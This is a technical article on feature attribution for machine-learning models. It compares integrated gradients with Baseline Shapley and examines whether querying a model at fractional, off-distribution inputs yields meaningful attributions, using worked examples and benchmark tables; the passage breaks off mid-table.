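# Querying a model at partly removed features: off-distribution inputs in continuous relaxations of feature subsets

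## How does keeping or removing a feature become a matter of degree?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on a single input. The model takes a list of numbers, its features, and returns one number, its score. In an image classifier, the features are pixel intensities and the score is the strength of one label, such as "fireboat". In a lending model, the features are things like income and age, and the score might be an estimated chance of default. An attribution gives each feature a number that represents how much it contributed to the score on that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied such a method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist may want to check whether the grade is based on actual lesions.

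In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the score is its coefficient multiplied by its value. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, and the nearest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a one-feature network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it alone produced the score.

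Many methods avoid this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline x', a reference input whose values stand for removed features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, or a sample from the training data (used in a variant called expected gradients). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero, and they use a black image for an object classifier.

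The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the model's training examples came. For photographs, it covers very little of the space of possible inputs, since setting every pixel at random almost always produces static. Researchers commonly assume that realistic data lie near the data manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. An input is off-distribution if it is improbable under the training distribution or outside its support. The model still returns a score for such an input, because the arithmetic runs on any list of numbers, but training has constrained that score only indirectly.

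### Subsets as the corners of a cube

A network with ten inputs cannot accept nine. To "remove" a feature, an attribution method therefore has to put something in its place, and the simplest thing to put there is the baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the result as a function of the subset S of features that stay:

v(S) = f(x_S; x'_rest)

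The subset function v(S) is the output of the model f when the features in S take their values from the input x and the rest take theirs from the baseline x'. Keeping every feature gives v = f(x), and keeping none gives v = f(x'). v depends only on whole-subset inputs, in which every feature has either its real value or its baseline value.

A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets. If 1 marks a kept feature and 0 a removed one, each subset is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Two features give the four corners of a square, and three give the eight corners of an ordinary cube. The baseline is the corner of all zeros, and the real input is the opposite corner of all ones. An edge joins two corners that differ in one feature, so the change in v along an edge is the effect of adding that feature to a particular set of others.

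The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages those edge effects for each feature over all the orders in which the features could arrive. Applied to v, it is called Baseline Shapley. Exact calculation is difficult because there are so many corners. Twenty features give 1,048,576 corners, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible for more than twenty features. A 100 by 100 pixel image, with one feature per pixel, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ corners, a number with 3,011 digits.

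### Filling in the cube

The yes-or-no choice becomes a matter of degree once each feature i gets a fraction aᵢ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the feature has moved from its baseline value towards its real one. Its blended value is x'ᵢ + aᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). Feeding all the blended values to the model gives

g(a) = f(x' + a(x − x'))

with the multiplication done feature by feature. This is the interpolation relaxation. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, build their continuous version of subset selection in this way, replacing the model's call on a subset of features with a call on a blend.

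At the corners nothing has changed. A fraction of 1 returns xᵢ and a fraction of 0 returns x'ᵢ, so if a consists of ones for the features in S and zeros elsewhere, g(a) is exactly v(S). Everywhere else in the cube at least one feature lies strictly between its two values, and the input is a fractional input. The corner values do not determine g there. Someone who had computed and stored all 2ⁿ of them would still have to query the model again at each new point. (There are other ways to fill in the cube: the multilinear extension, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to Guillermo Owen, averages v over random subsets instead.)

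A fractional input looks different in images and in text. With a black baseline, setting every fraction to 0.5 halves a photograph's brightness. If the fractions vary from pixel to pixel, some pixels are dimmed more than others. In a text model, the features are usually embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and the point halfway between a word's embedding and the zero vector generally doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text network either, but they use it because, they argue, training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

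The main reason to accept such inputs is that they make gradients available. A function on subsets has no derivative, so the only way to learn what a feature does is to flip it and query the model again. With g, a single backward pass through the network returns the partial derivatives for all n features. Another reason is that one path through the cube can stand in for an enormous number of subsets. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that following even one ordering of the features in a 10,000-pixel image takes 10,000 model calls, and there are 10,000 factorial orderings, while their path method needs 20 to 300 calls in total. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses the same path method to approximate Shapley values, because the computation needed to find them exactly grows exponentially with the number of features.

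Axiotis and colleagues call the step from subsets to fractions a lightweight assumption because the loss functions of deep learning are already continuous. Continuity does guarantee that g has a value at every point of the cube and that the value does not jump, but not that the value reflects anything the model learned from data.

### Integrated gradients

Suppose all the fractions rise together, from 0 to 1, at the same rate. The point a = (α, …, α) then travels along the cube's main diagonal, and in input space the blend x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from baseline to input. By the chain rule, the partial derivative of g with respect to feature i's fraction is

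∂g/∂aᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x' + α(x − x').

Over a small step dα, feature i contributes this derivative times dα to the change in the score. Adding up its contributions along the whole diagonal gives the attribution that Sundararajan and colleagues named integrated gradients, or IG:

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂aᵢ) dα = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

For the flat-topped network from earlier, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. IG is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the feature gets full credit.

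The formula predates its use on neural networks, and economists know it as the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing the cost of a joint service. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) considers a firm whose spending on an imported good is the product of amount, price and exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values assigns them 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5 for a rise of 86. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from the initial to the final values assigns them about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

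That agreement is no accident. Completeness is the property that attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, and for IG the proof takes two lines. The chain rule gives the first and the fundamental theorem of calculus the second:

d/dα f(x' + α(x − x')) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x'))

Σᵢ IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) f(x' + α(x − x')) dα = f(x) − f(x')

Completeness does not require a straight path. Sun and Sundararajan derive the same result for other smooth paths, each of which gives its own attributions, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*, note that the path may have kinks and may even double back. The sum of the attributions depends only on the two endpoints. A path from the black image to the photograph that passed through television static would also satisfy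 completeness, so completeness is no evidence that the inputs along the way were sensible.

Sundararajan and colleagues also defended the straight line by claiming that path methods are the only ones to satisfy a short list of axioms, and that among single paths only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated, because the theorem behind it comes from cost-sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises, whereas a network's score can fall as its inputs increase. Adding another axiom repairs the claim. More importantly here, none of the axioms refers to the training distribution. They constrain how an attribution must respond to the function f, and they assume that f is worth evaluating at every point.

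*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the gradient at each α by a weight. This could reduce the influence of a suspect part of the path, but completeness then fails in general.

### Computing the integral

For a deep network nobody has a closed formula for the integral, so software replaces it with a Riemann sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), with k running from 1 to m

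Only the last point is the real input, so a run with 50 steps takes 49 of its 50 gradients at blends of x and x'. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check completeness numerically by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x'), and to increase the number of steps, m, if the two don't match.

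The check is easy to fail. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) measured the gap for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on roughly 40,000 photographs that it labels correctly. The relative error in the total was 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. These figures are lower bounds on the error in the individual attributions, because overestimates for some pixels cancel underestimates for others.

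An approximation can also pass the check and be wrong. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed the integral exactly by using the piecewise linearity of many networks. In such networks, the straight path breaks into segments on which the gradient is constant, so the integral becomes a finite sum. They compared this exact answer with the usual approximation on three small image classifiers, using enough steps to satisfy the recommended check. The mean relative error was between 25% and 45%. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer samples.

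Recent work uses more points. The final calculation in *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five others, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Adding points reduces only the numerical error. It brings the sum closer to the exact integral of the model's gradients over fractional inputs, whether or not those gradients are informative.

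### A model with two features

Model A, the smallest useful example, is the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey also use this example. Its subset function has four values.

| Features kept | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

Neither feature affects the output without the other. Since each feature runs from 0 to 1, the fraction of a feature that is kept equals its value, so g(a) = a₁ · a₂. At the midpoint of the square, where both features are half present, the model returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

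The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the diagonal, so IG₁ = ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5. By symmetry, IG₂ = 0.5. These attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Other paths give different attributions that also sum to 1. The curved path x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 and 2/3, and following the edges of the square, changing feature 1 first, gives 0 and 1.

Axiotis and colleagues prove that a feature's IG attribution differs from the effect of that feature alone by at most half the largest total interaction between one feature and the others, measured by the second derivatives of g. In model A that bound is 0.5. Feature 1 alone changes the score by 0 and its IG attribution is 0.5, so the difference equals the bound. All of that attribution comes from inputs at which both features are partly present.

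Twenty steps of the Riemann sum give 0.525 for each feature, a total 5% too high. One gradient query at the midpoint, a fractional input, gives the exact attribution of (0.5, 0.5), because the gradient grows in proportion to α.

Replacing model A with x₁² · x₂ leaves every row of the table above unchanged, but the midpoint value drops from 0.25 to 0.125 and the IG attributions become 2/3 and 1/3. The two models agree on every whole-subset input, so the difference in their attributions comes entirely from fractional inputs.

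Sun and Sundararajan did not need to worry about this, because their function was a known formula, "not learned from data", and a firm can buy four and a half units at a price between the old one and the new. Nothing guarantees that a trained network's output at a fractional input is meaningful. If the two features are measurements that always rise and fall together, examples near (0.5, 0.5) may be plentiful in the training data, while the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie off the data manifold, as Sarpong and Commey observe. If the features are yes-or-no entries on a form, every training example is at a corner, and 0.25 is the model's output for a case that cannot occur. This leaves open whether it was legitimate to query the model at the midpoint.

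## Are fractional inputs needed at all?

In principle, attribution can avoid queries like the midpoint one, which would make the doubt about them matter less. A second way to extend the subset function v to fractions computes values throughout the cube from the corner values alone, so it never runs the model on a blended input. Applying the procedure that derives IG from the interpolation relaxation to this extension gives the Shapley value.

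### Averaging over random subsets

The interpolation relaxation g treats a fraction as an amount, whereas Owen's multilinear extension treats it as a probability. Each feature i keeps its real value with probability aᵢ, independently of the others, and otherwise takes its baseline value. The extension, written h here, is the average of v over the random subsets that result:

h(a) = Σ_S v(S) · ∏_{i in S} aᵢ · ∏_{i not in S} (1 − aᵢ)

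The two products together give the probability of drawing exactly the subset S. If every fraction is 0 or 1, one subset has probability 1, so h equals v at the corners, just as g does. With two features and both fractions at 0.5, h is the plain average of the four corner values.

Suppose the input is a photograph, the baseline is black, and all fractions are 0.5. One finds g by running the model once, on the photograph at half brightness. One finds h by running the model on many copies at full brightness, each with a different random half of the pixels blacked out, and averaging the scores.

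An exact average would need all 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice people sample them. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) gave what they believe was the first sampling algorithm built on Owen's idea. For a given probability q, the algorithm draws a 1 with probability q and a 0 otherwise for every feature except j, and sets the features that drew 0 to a baseline of zero. It runs the model on this input with feature j present and again with it absent, and records the difference. It repeats this for values of q spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and averages the results. Every draw is 0 or 1, so the model receives only whole-subset inputs, and q affects how many features are kept without being passed to the model.

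### From the diagonal to the Shapley value

The average that this algorithm estimates is the Shapley value, and the proof is short. Hold every fraction fixed except aᵢ. Then h is a straight line in aᵢ, and its slope is its value at aᵢ = 1 minus its value at aᵢ = 0. In other words, the slope is the average effect of adding feature i to a random subset of the other features. On the main diagonal, where every fraction equals t, a particular subset S of those other n − 1 features has probability t^|S| · (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|). Hence

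∂h/∂aᵢ (t, …, t) = Σ_S t^|S| · (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over the subsets without i. The terms in square brackets do not depend on t, so integrating from 0 to 1 only requires a standard integral. For a subset with s features,

∫₀¹ t^s · (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dt = s! · (n − 1 − s)! / n!

The right-hand side is the share of the n! orderings in which the features of S come first, feature i comes next and the rest follow. The integral therefore averages the effect of adding feature i over all orderings, which for v is Baseline Shapley, or BShap:

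BShapᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂aᵢ (t, …, t) dt

To see this without the algebra, suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, and when a given feature arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t.

The formula for IG is the same with g in place of h. Both methods integrate a partial derivative along the main diagonal of the same cube, and both satisfy completeness because g and h agree at the two ends of the diagonal. Any difference between IG and BShap comes from the values g and h take inside the cube.

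### Where the two agree

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the fact that the multilinear extension h is the only function that matches v at every corner and changes linearly with each fraction when the others are held fixed. In a multilinear model, terms can multiply different features together but never raise one to a power. Each blended value changes linearly with its fraction, so for such a model g also changes linearly with each fraction. Therefore, g and h are the same function.

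Model A, the product x₁ · x₂, is of this kind because the average of its four corner values, 0, 0, 0 and 1, equals its midpoint output of 0.25. For this model, a single fractional query therefore gives the average output over the four valid inputs, even when the features are yes-or-no. This doesn't work for x₁² · x₂. Its corner values are the same as Model A's, so BShap still assigns 0.5 to each feature, but the midpoint output and the IG attributions change.

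For an additive model such as x₁² + x₂², the two extensions disagree inside the cube, but the attributions agree because each feature has the same effect whatever the value of the other. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods coincide for all initial and final values if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. Outside this class, the methods can still agree at particular inputs. For example, if a function treats two features alike, both methods split the total equally when the features have equal values.

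Deep networks almost never belong to the class, so the size of the gap matters in practice. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, measured it on simulated tabular data. They generated 10,000 examples from a known formula, added noise, fitted a network and compared the two attributions on 100 inputs. One formula was additive in five features, so the true gap was zero, and they judged the fitted network's gap not substantial. The other had eight features and several kinds of interaction, including a maximum and an absolute value. The two methods differ even for that true formula, and the network's gaps were not much larger. They concluded that the differences are "not excessively big".

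We can learn little about off-distribution inputs from that result, because the simulation contained none. Feng and colleagues drew every feature independently and uniformly between −1 and 2 and set the baseline to 0.5, the centre of that range, so every corner and every blend lay inside the region the training data covered.

### Two functions where they differ

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on the cube of a sum and on a minimum, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). These are the corner values:

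| Features kept | Input to the model | (x₁ + x₂)³ | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | (5, 0) | 125 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (5, 1) | 216 | 1 |

For the cube of the sum, feature 1 raises the output by 125 if it is added first and by 216 − 1 = 215 if it is added second, so BShap gives it the average, 170. Feature 2 raises the output by 1 or 91, which averages to 46. For IG, both partial derivatives equal 3(x₁ + x₂)², which is 108α² at the point (5α, α) on the straight path and averages 36 over the path. Multiplying this average by each feature's change, 5 and 1, gives attributions of 180 and 36. The extensions differ much more than the attributions. At the midpoint, g is 3³ = 27, while h is 342/4 = 85.5.

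Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG answer a bit more principled, because its 5 to 1 ratio matches the ratio of the inputs. They call this property proportionality. If the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values.

For the minimum, IG gives 0 and 1, because feature 2 is the smaller of the two at every point along (5α, α) and so only its gradient is non-zero. For BShap, Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 0.5 for each feature. Feature 1 contributes min(5, 0) − min(0, 0) = 0 if it is added first and min(5, 1) − min(0, 1) = 1 if it is added second, which averages to 0.5, and the same calculation applies to feature 2. The printed values result if an absent feature is left out of the minimum instead of being set to 0. Feature 1 alone then scores 5, feature 2 alone scores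 1, and the averages are (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Their explanation that feature 1 pushes the minimum up and feature 2 pushes it down fits only this second reading.

With the corrected values, BShap gives the same attributions for the minimum as for model A, since the two have identical corner values. These attributions would not change if feature 1 were 5,000. IG's attributions do reflect that feature 2 is the bottleneck, and this information comes from fractional inputs.

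The extra sensitivity has a drawback. If feature 1 stays at 5 and feature 2 rises from 1 to 5.1, feature 1 becomes the smaller input and IG gives it all the credit. Feature 2's attribution falls from 1 to 0, even though its value rose and the minimum never decreases when an input rises. BShap gives feature 2 an attribution of 2.5, half of the new total of 5. BShap satisfies demand monotonicity, the axiom that rules out such reversals, and IG does not. In Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness results, the axioms for the two methods differ only in that BShap has demand monotonicity where IG has proportionality.

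### Cutting features into small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a way to derive IG directly from the Shapley value. Their construction divides the change in each feature into m equal steps of size (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)/m and treats each step as a separate player, so n features give n · m players. Each feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values.

In the picture of the cube, this lays a grid inside it. A random order of the steps is a random walk on the grid from baseline to input, and the attribution averages over all such walks. When m is 1, the walks follow the edges of the cube and the result is BShap. As m grows, the walks crowd around the diagonal, because once half of a very large number of shuffled steps have happened, close to half of each feature's steps have happened too. If the model is smooth, the average converges to IG. The two worked examples show the transition:

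| Steps per feature | (x₁ + x₂)³ | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (BShap) | 170 and 46 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2 | 175 and 41 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 5 | 178 and 38 | 1/6 and 5/6 |
| Limit (IG) | 180 and 36 | 0 and 1 |

This makes IG look like a finer-grained Shapley value, but the finer grid requires new queries. For two features and five steps, the grid has 36 points, and only four are corners. The average includes the model's scores at the other 32, so the method assumes that a feature at half its value is half present and that the model's output there is useful. Shapley's rule doesn't cover partial presence, since each player is either in a coalition or out of it.

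"Half" also depends on the scale used to measure the feature. An income of 10,000 is halfway from 1,000 to 19,000 on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale halfway is about 4,400. BShap uses only the two end values of each feature, so it gives the same attributions on both scales. IG follows a different path on each, and its attributions can change. For example, the IG attributions for x₁ · x₂ and x₁² · x₂ differ because the second model is the first with feature 1 recorded as its square root.

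### Which inputs look more realistic?

A method that avoids fractional inputs can still query the model at unrealistic ones. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that IG does better than BShap in this respect. With a black baseline, IG's path passes through versions of the photograph at different intensities, while BShap is likely to build less realistic inputs that mix black pixels with original ones. They make this point as a remark and report no test of it.

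The remark is plausible for photographs with a black baseline, because dim photographs are much more common than photographs with half their pixels blacked out at random. It is less plausible for other baselines, since blending with random noise gives a grainy picture and blending with another photograph gives a double exposure. Grouping the pixels also weakens it, because a photograph with one black rectangle looks much like a photograph of something partly hidden.

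In tabular data, blends suit correlated measurements and whole subsets suit categories, but a single row can contain both kinds of feature. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi's test case, a model of diabetes progression, uses six blood measurements, some of which may be correlated, and a code for sex.

In text with a zero-vector baseline, removing a token either partly or fully leaves an input that is not a sentence. If the baseline is instead a blank token that appeared often in training, inputs that keep or remove each token fully are more likely than fractional inputs to resemble the training data.

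The baseline can make an input off-distribution even when every feature is either fully kept or fully removed. Heidari and Rabusseau explain networks that predict properties of molecular graphs, and they remove an atom by giving it the average feature values. If those features encode the chemical element, a "removed" atom is a mixture of elements, so the input contains the kind of in-between value that BShap was supposed to avoid.

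The claim about realism therefore holds for dimmed photographs and does not carry over to data in general. (A different definition of the Shapley value fills removed features with values that the data make likely given the features that stay, which the next section takes up.)

### What it costs to use whole subsets only

BShap needs no gradients, so it also works for decision trees, where IG is undefined. Feng and colleagues recommend it for tabular data mainly for this reason. The obstacle has always been the number of subsets to evaluate, which recent estimators have greatly reduced for models with tens or hundreds of features.

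In tests on small networks, Okhrati and Lipani's sampler had lower variance than the older approach of drawing random orderings. They reduced the variance further by pairing each random subset with its complement, so that one draw serves both q and 1 − q. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refines the estimate of the same integral. Plain sampling at a given q produces mostly subsets of about the same size and hardly ever very small or very large ones. The new method spreads its draws more evenly over subset sizes and reweights the results to compensate. On a table with 15 features describing concrete-like mixtures, it took 14.7 seconds for a tree model and 259 seconds for a neural network, roughly 46 times faster than exact calculation, and nearly reproduced the exact ranking of the features. On a crime dataset with 121 features, where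 exact calculation is infeasible, it took 5 minutes for the tree model and 28 minutes for the neural network.

Those times do not transfer to attributing a single output. In that study, v(S) is the accuracy of a model retrained on the features in S, and the timings include the retraining. Retraining avoids all off-distribution inputs, since each model receives only the features it was trained on. But the result describes how useful each feature is to a whole family of models, and does not depend on the score that one existing model gave to one input.

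Heidari and Rabusseau explain a single output. They query the original model on a sample of whole-subset inputs and fit a compact stand-in for its subset function that is linear in each fraction. The stand-in can take fractional inputs because, with this linearity, each fraction acts as the probability of keeping that feature. Its derivative along the diagonal is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so n evaluations determine it and give the stand-in's integral exactly. On small molecules, as few as 50 queries of the original model gave attributions with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact Shapley values (1 would mean identical up to scale). Competing samplers needed 10 to 100 times as many queries. The method relies on atoms interacting mainly with their neighbours in the graph, so a model with many long-range interactions would need a larger stand-in and more queries.

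### From BShap to IG on images

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features if each colour channel counts separately. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) made something close to BShap feasible at this size and produced the most direct comparison of the two methods on images so far.

Schut and colleagues switch features on in blocks. They put the features in a random order, divide that order into blocks of equal size, and move the blocks from baseline to real values one after another. Within a block, all the fractions rise together, as in IG. While one block is moving, features in earlier blocks have their real values and features in later blocks have their baseline values. Averaging over all orders gives Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, or MBS. With one feature per block, each movement follows an edge of the cube, the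 integral along it is the change in v, and MBS equals BShap. With all features in a single block, MBS equals IG. Schut and colleagues prove that, for every block size, MBS satisfies eight axioms that IG is known to satisfy, including completeness.

The practical version, MMBS, samples a limited number of orders and takes one gradient per block, at a random point in that block's movement. Its estimates are correct on average, but completeness no longer holds exactly for a finite sample. MMBS still uses fractional inputs. With eight blocks, an eighth of the features share a fraction at any query and the rest have whole values.

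The first experiment measured how close each setting comes to BShap on a small network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. BShap can't be computed exactly even at this size, so the reference was an average over 10,000 random orders for each of 40 pictures. A second, independent run of 10,000 orders gave a very similar result, which suggests that the reference is reliable. The error is the squared distance from the reference map divided by the squared size of that map, so a map of all zeros scores 1.

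With eight or more blocks, MMBS came very close to the reference. With one block, which is IG, the error stayed above 1.1, so by this measure a blank map approximates BShap better than IG does. The error depends on a map's overall size as well as its pattern, so the two maps could still have something in common despite a score above 1. But the score does rule out using IG to approximate BShap on this network, and that approximation is one of the reasons people give for using path methods. The large disagreement appears when all the pixels are blended at once. Blending only 98 at a time, as MMBS does with eight blocks, and leaving the rest unblended hardly changes the result.

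The evidence is more limited for the two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Schut and colleagues could compute the reference from only 100 random orders on 16 images for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 30 orders on 8 images for a vision transformer. They therefore also compared MMBS with a long run of its own 128-block version. One or two blocks again gave errors above 1.1. The error stopped depending on the number of blocks at about 16 blocks for the transformer and about 64 for ResNet50.

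Running time explains why the reference was so short. The times below are for a single random order:

| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled BShap | 0.333 s | 696 s | 6,064 s |
| MMBS, 128 blocks | 0.395 s | 3.70 s | 4.48 s |
| MMBS, 8 blocks | 0.014 s | 0.228 s | 0.279 s |
| MMBS, 1 block (IG) | 0.002 s | 0.021 s | 0.045 s |

At these rates, the 1,024 orders that Schut and colleagues use for an MMBS map take about four minutes on ResNet50. Sampled BShap would take more than eight days for the same number of orders on ResNet50, and 72 days on the transformer. IG needs far less computation than either method, with 256 gradients compared to 8,192 for MMBS.

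They then ran a deletion test on 1,000 images per network. The test replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's score as it does so. A lower average score is better, because a good map should give the highest attribution to the features whose removal lowers the score most. Both the maps and the test used an all-zero baseline, which after the usual rescaling of the inputs is the average training colour, not black.

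| Attribution map | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBS, 8 blocks | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Guided IG with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, and Guided IG replaces IG's straight line with a path that adapts to the model. MMBS had the best average on all three networks, though on the transformer its lead over Guided IG with SmoothGrad was negligible. SmoothGrad improved IG everywhere and made MMBS slightly worse. The ResNet50 result can't be fully credited to BShap itself, because eight blocks are far fewer than the 64 at which the error settled.

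The choice of baseline complicates the comparison. Schut and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet50 with five baselines: black, white, all-zero, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. For a picture of a toucan, the network gave the toucan label less than 0.5% on each baseline. All five would therefore count as neutral by the usual criterion, but the maps looked different. Across the 1,000 images, the best score for each test baseline always came from the MMBS map that used the same baseline.

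| Baseline of both map and test | IG | MMBS |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| White | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| All-zero | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| Noise | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Blur | 0.071 | 0.016 |

Some of this advantage comes from the deletion test itself, which queries mixtures of real and baseline pixels, the same kind of input that BShap averages over. The advantage shrinks when the map and the test use different baselines. MMBS beats IG in 12 of the 20 such combinations. Four of those wins come from maps made with a noise baseline, and only one from maps made with a black baseline. When the map's baseline is black and the test's is white, MMBS scores 0.183 and IG scores 0.080.

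## Does a model's output at a fractional input mean anything?

On large networks, IG takes far less compute than methods that query only whole subsets, so people have a practical reason to hope that its fractional queries are legitimate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended those queries when they introduced the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a year before they published its axioms.

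### The 2016 defence

Nobody can read a deep network line by line the way one reads a hand-written program, so Sundararajan and colleagues proposed probing it with scaled-down copies of the input, hoping to trigger all the internal steps that lead to the score. They tried this on an image classifier called Inception, a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, and a language model.

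The molecule model has the strangest fractional inputs. It describes each atom by a one-hot encoding, a list with a 1 for the atom's element and 0 everywhere else, and it encodes pairs of atoms similarly. With a baseline of all zeros and α = 0.4, the 1 for carbon becomes 0.4. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the scaled lists "are not valid featurizations of molecules". They argue that the network can still process them because all its operations work on real numbers, not just zeros and ones. They add that the scaled entries should not be spurious inputs, since each stays between 0 and 1.

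The model returns a score for a fractional input because it accepts real numbers, but that doesn't make the score meaningful. Keeping each entry within its normal range excludes some bad inputs, such as those with an entry of 50 or −3. But the entries together can still form an unrealistic input, as in television static, where every pixel is within its normal range.

They had a better argument for photographs. They expected Inception to be robust to changes in brightness because "presumably there are some low brightness images in the training set". This is plausible, but they don't report checking how many such images there were or how dark they were. IG's path runs all the way to black, and at α = 0.02 a pixel at the maximum of 255 falls to about 5. Very dark blends matter a good deal because the score for most photographs had already levelled off by about α = 0.2.

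Their remaining argument covers networks in which scaling has no natural meaning. Such networks often consist largely of ReLUs, units that output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As the fractions rise from the baseline, these units switch on one after another, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the path therefore covers the events that produce the score fairly thoroughly. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

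The argument holds for a single unit. If the model is max(0, x − 2), with baseline 0 and input 5, the unit switches on at α = 0.4 and its gradient is 1 from there on. IG is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which equals the unit's output.

The argument is weaker for a deep network, because a unit in a later layer can switch on partway along the path and off again before the end. Such a unit contributes nothing to the score at the baseline or at the real input, but its gradients in between still move credit from some features to others.

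Sundararajan and colleagues also compared IG with the gradient at the original photograph. On 82 of 100 photographs, IG placed a larger share of its attribution inside a box that people had drawn around the object. The average difference was 8.4 percentage points. This suggests that gradients at dimmed photographs contain useful information, although the gradient at the original photograph is a weak competitor because it fails wherever the score is flat.

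IG exposed a real flaw in the molecule model, but this does not show that the model's outputs at fractional molecules meant anything. In one version of the network, several carbon atoms with different neighbours all received an attribution of 0.0043. That version had only one convolution layer, the step that combines information from neighbouring atoms, so any two atoms of the same element with the same numbers of each type of bond contributed identically. They also contribute identically at valid inputs, and BShap would have given them equal attributions too.

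In the same paper, Sundararajan and colleagues are wary of photographs with blacked-out pixels, since the model's score might fall merely because the training set contained nothing like them. The same doubt applies to the score for an input with 0.4 of a carbon atom.

### Which features can be half present?

Whether a fraction names a possible state depends on the kind of feature and on the baseline.

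| Feature | Real value and baseline | Halfway | A possible state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel brightness | 200 and 0 | 100 | Yes, a dimmer pixel |
| Blood pressure | 140 and 100 | 120 | Yes |
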